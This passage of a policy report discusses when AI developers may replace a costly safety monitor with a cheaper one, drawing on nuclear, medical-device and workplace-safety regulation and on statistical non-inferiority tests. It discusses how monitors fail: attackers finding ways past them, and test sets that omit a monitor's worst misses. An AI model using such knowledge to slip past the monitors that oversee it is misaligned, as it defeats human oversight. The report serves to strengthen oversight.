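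The FDA has a newer procedure that fits monitors better. A manufacturer of a device that uses AI can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which lists the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results would pass. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The manufacturer still does the testing, but it agrees on the criteria with the FDA before it sees any results.

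### Workplace safety in Britain

British law requires employers to reduce risks to a level "as low as is reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An employer has to adopt a safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A "reverse ALARP" argument uses this comparison to claim that the law allows an employer to remove an existing safeguard, because removing it would save a lot of money and add little risk. OGUK's *Guidelines on Risk Related Decision Making* (2022), written for the British offshore oil and gas industry, contain a section on avoiding this argument.

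The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, told inspectors of hazardous sites in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* that the law rules out accepting "a less protected but significantly cheaper option". Relaxing a safeguard should be exceptional, for example when new evidence shows that a substance is far less toxic than people thought, or when the number of people at risk has fallen sharply. The employer makes the case for its safety measures, and a team of inspectors judges it. Older HSE guidance adds that a cost-benefit analysis cannot be the only argument in an ALARP decision and cannot undermine existing good practice. HSE has since withdrawn the inspectors' guidance and is reviewing its wider ALARP guidelines, but it does not intend to change the principles of its framework for deciding which risks are tolerable.

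The inspectors' guidance gives a rough method for judging whether a measure's cost is grossly disproportionate. Inspectors work out the cost per death prevented, then divide it by the value of preventing a death, which was then about £1 million. If the risk is already low, the employer may be able to reject the measure when the result is above 1 or 2. If the risk is close to intolerable, the result has to be at least 10 for the employer to reject it.

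In the earlier example, the costly monitor cost about $167 million for each additional serious harm it prevented. If each harm is a single death, the result is over 100, and a developer without such a monitor would not have to install it. If each harm is an epidemic that kills 1,000 people, the cost per death prevented is about $167,000, the result is well below 1, and the developer would have to install the monitor.

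It should be harder to remove a safeguard than to decide against installing it. One reason is that the estimated frequency of an accident can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, as HSE notes, and a company that hopes to save money may pick the convenient end of the range. Another is that the company has already paid for the safeguard, so removing it saves little. This second reason applies mainly to physical equipment. It is weak for monitors, because most of their cost is the computing they use every day.

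Under HSE's approach, an employer must adopt every reasonably practicable measure or combination of measures, not just one. By the same rule, a developer with a good, cheap probe would have to explain why it could not also run the costly monitor, at least on the conversations that the probe flags as suspicious.

### What AI developers have to do now

Neither the EU's code for general-purpose AI nor California's law on frontier models requires a developer to declare a margin when it replaces a monitor.

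The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office on each model that could cause large-scale harm and explain why they consider the risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reason to think this explanation no longer holds, so replacing a monitor could require an update if the report relied on the old one. For their most capable models, they also update it at least every six months, with some exceptions. The code's "safety margin" is the room for error that a developer leaves when judging whether the overall risk is acceptable, and it does not limit how much worse a new safeguard may be.

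The code comes closest to an equivalence test in its rules for "similarly safe or safer" models, which need less testing. The developer compares a new model with one whose risks it has already found acceptable. The new model's scores on tests of dangerous capabilities may exceed the old model's only by a negligible amount, and known differences between the two, including differences in safeguards, must give no reason to expect more risk. The code does not define "negligible." Another weakness, which the provision shares with the no-detected-harm rule for releasing a replacement, is that a developer that has done little testing will have found few reasons to expect more risk.

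California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But if the framework mentions only "monitoring", a developer can swap one monitor for another without changing it, so the public may never hear about the swap. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. This might cover an unfounded claim that a new monitor is as good as the old one.

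Companies have mostly set absolute standards in their frameworks. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for red-teaming to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent help towards a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 required safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 relied on safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model's risks are acceptable. None of these versions set a margin for replacing a monitor. The companies revise their frameworks often, so they can change the standard.

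If a standard only sets a minimum level of performance, a developer can replace a monitor that far exceeds the minimum with one that barely meets it. A purely comparative standard lets a developer replace a poor monitor with an equally poor one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids both problems by limiting the increase in risk and the total risk.

### Four views of the burden of proof

The argument for requiring a declared margin and a non-inferiority test before every replacement is about incentives. The developer saves money while other people bear the risk, so it should have to provide the evidence, as nuclear operators do, and it should not benefit from testing less. However, a developer could meet every statistical requirement with a test set that leaves out the cheaper monitor's worst failures.

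Others might prefer to judge the whole system by how much harm gets through, since that is what matters to potential victims. A cheap monitor on all traffic can prevent more harm than a costly monitor on a tenth of it. The NRC accepts arguments of this kind. Operators can submit related changes together, including some that raise the risk and others that lower it. However, they have to calculate the effect of each change that raises the risk, and they may not offset a higher risk from likely events with a lower risk from unlikely ones. If they later alter one part of an approved package, they have to check whether the rest is still acceptable.

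Similar conditions would make the whole-system argument more convincing for monitors. The developer would have to extend coverage on the day it removes the costly monitor, because a promise to spend the savings later provides no protection in the meantime. It could not use better detection of fraud to offset worse detection of requests for help with weapons. If it later cut the additional coverage, its justification for the replacement would no longer hold.

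A third view is that adversarial testing should come before statistical testing, because attackers adapt. If a single experienced red-teamer finds a reliable way past the cheap monitor, that is stronger evidence than a thousand routine test cases could provide. But red-teaming is much better at ruling a monitor out than at showing that it is good enough, because successful attacks on strong systems are rare. It therefore makes sense to red-team a candidate before paying for a large paired test, and to reject it if it has a serious weakness that the costly monitor doesn't share.

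The most permissive view is that developers should disclose what they did without having to pass a fixed test. Researchers do not yet agree on how to measure a monitor's performance under attack. A test written into law could soon be out of date, and developers might design monitors to pass it. Disclosure lets outside experts criticise the evidence while the methods improve. However, developers may leave out important evidence if they choose what to disclose. In Singh's audit of compressed language models, none of the 16 claims included a margin or the relevant item-level results. Disclosure also has no effect on a developer that is willing to accept the criticism.

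### When the demand for proof protects a worse monitor

A strict test can delay an improvement. Suppose the cheap monitor catches 1 percentage point more than the costly one, the two disagree on 7% of cases, and the margin is 2 points. If the developer has only 300 harmful conversations, the cheap monitor has to score about 1 point better on them to pass. It will fail about half the time, and the developer will then keep a monitor that is worse and more expensive.

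Rejecting a good monitor by mistake does real but limited harm. The old monitor stays in place until the developer has collected more cases, and in the meantime users go without the 1-point gain. Accepting a bad monitor by mistake can do much more harm, because its true detection rate could be 10 or 20 points lower and the developer might not notice for months.

A developer can show a large improvement with very little data. In the earlier coverage example, the cheap monitor catches 80% of all harm and the costly one catches 9%. Twenty harmful conversations are enough to show that gain, and the lower end of its 95% interval would be roughly 50 percentage points. A developer who fails to get such a monitor approved has probably tested the wrong outcome by comparing the monitors only on conversations that both read.

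The developer needs to prove non-inferiority only if it wants to switch off the costly monitor. It can immediately run the cheap one on all the traffic that the costly one never reads, without reducing anyone's protection, provided that reviewers can handle the extra false alarms.

The objection is strongest when the costly monitor has stopped working, for example because attackers have published a way past it. Waiting for a full test would leave users exposed, so the developer should be able to switch immediately to whichever monitor does best against current attacks. Approval for the switch should have an expiry date, so that the replacement does not become permanent without a full test.

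### Five reporting rules, adapted to monitors

Singh proposes that anyone who claims a compressed model is equivalent to the original should declare a margin, run the paired test at that margin, report how many individual answers changed, compare the sample size with the number required, and release the results for each item. Singh argues that the same rules suit any comparison between two models similar enough to be worth comparing, whether or not compression is involved.

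To show what the rules add, Singh reports the comparison of GPTQ and AWQ on mathematics problems twice. The first version gives only the two accuracies, which are 0.58 points apart, so a reader would probably conclude that the methods are equally good. The second uses the same data but adds the margin of 2 points, the share of problems on which the methods disagreed, the required sample size, the results for each problem and a 95% interval for the difference, from −2.24 to +1.34 points. From this version, a reader can see that the interval extends past the margin and that the test was too small.

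The next table adapts the rules to monitors. The last column applies them to the earlier example in which the costly monitor caught 900 of 1,000 harmful conversations and the cheap one caught 890.

| Singh's rule | What a developer would report about a monitor | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Declare a margin | Separate margins for misses and false alarms, and for each serious category of harm, fixed before the test | 2 points for misses |
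| Run the paired test | The interval for the difference, with both monitors at the thresholds they will use | −2.6 to +0.6 points, so non-inferiority not shown |
| Report item-level changes | How many harmful conversations only one monitor caught, and how many both missed | 40 lost, 30 gained, 70 missed by both |
| Cite the required sample size | The number of independent attacks needed and the number tested | About 1,370 needed, 1,000 tested |
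| Release per-item outputs | Counts for the public, full conversations for auditors | The four counts in the paired table |

For monitors, the developer also has to report details that Singh's rules do not cover, such as how it set each threshold and what counts as one false alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* treats these choices as part of the claim. If a researcher changes one of them after the test, the old result does not carry over without further argument. Gao also wrote a program that works out the strongest claim the evidence supports and goes no further when data are missing. A developer could use a similar program to prevent approval based on a test with too few cases. Gao adds that the procedure assesses only a statistical claim and does not authorise deployment.

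The fifth rule is the hardest to apply. Singh could publish the answers to mathematics problems without risk, but the test cases for a monitor include working jailbreaks and questions about weapons. Removing the text would help, but if the developer still published the verdict on each type of attack, attackers could see which types only the cheap monitor misses.

Most of the statistical checking, however, does not require the text. Anyone can recalculate the paired test from the four counts in the paired table. The developer can also publish these counts for each family of attacks, under an anonymous label, so that readers can account for variants of the same attack. Auditors who have signed confidentiality agreements can read the conversations, check the labels, and judge whether the attacks were varied and difficult enough, which the counts do not show.

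Singh could not release the documents behind the audit because of copyright, so Singh published a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A developer could similarly publish hashes of its test conversations before running the monitors. An auditor could later confirm that the developer had not removed the attacks on which the cheap monitor did badly.

### Raising the standard with the stakes

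The proof required of a replacement monitor should depend on how much harm a miss can do and how soon the developer would find out. Replacing a monitor that looks for help with biological weapons requires stronger proof than replacing a spam filter.

Suppose an email service receives 10 million spam messages a day and switches to a cheaper filter that catches 1 percentage point fewer of them, so another 100,000 reach people's inboxes each day. If each takes two seconds to delete, users lose about 56 hours a day in total. This is a nuisance, but users mark the messages as spam, so the service can measure the loss within hours and restore the old filter the next day. The service also has as many test cases as it wants.

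For the bioweapons monitor, suppose there are 50 truly dangerous attempts a year. A margin of 2 percentage points would allow the cheaper monitor to miss one more of them each year, and that miss might stay hidden until someone is hurt. If the two monitors disagree on 7% of attacks, the test needs about 1,370 independent attacks. Real users would take about 27 years to make that many dangerous attempts, so nearly all the test cases would have to come from experts paid to invent them.

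| | Spam filter | Bioweapons monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | The company's choice, based on the nuisance to users | From a harm calculation with cautious inputs, discussed with biosecurity experts who do not profit from the savings |
| Reference | The current filter | The best monitor so far, tested again on current attacks |
| Main evidence | A paired test on recent messages | Paired tests for each category of harm, with a deliberately weakened control |
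| Attackers | Regular checks on new kinds of spam | Matched red teams that know how each monitor works |
| Who approves the switch | The product team | People who do not answer for the budget, with outside reviewers |
| If there are too few data | Try the new filter and watch the results | Keep the costly monitor |
| After the switch | User reports | Random audits and an expiry date for the approval |

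Many monitors fall between these two. A filter for insults in a chat service is close to the spam filter, because users see the insults it misses and report them. A monitor for cyberattacks is closer to the bioweapons monitor, because a successful attacker has a strong reason to hide the attack.

The strictest standard applies where test cases are hardest to find, so developers who test a cheap bioweapons monitor honestly will often have to report that they could not show non-inferiority. They can still use the cheap monitor to screen traffic for the costly one, as Anthropic's final system does with a probe. Developers who can afford this cascade gain little by removing the costly monitor. The cascade also needs a less demanding proof, because they have to show only that the cheap monitor forwards nearly all the harmful conversations the costly one would have caught.
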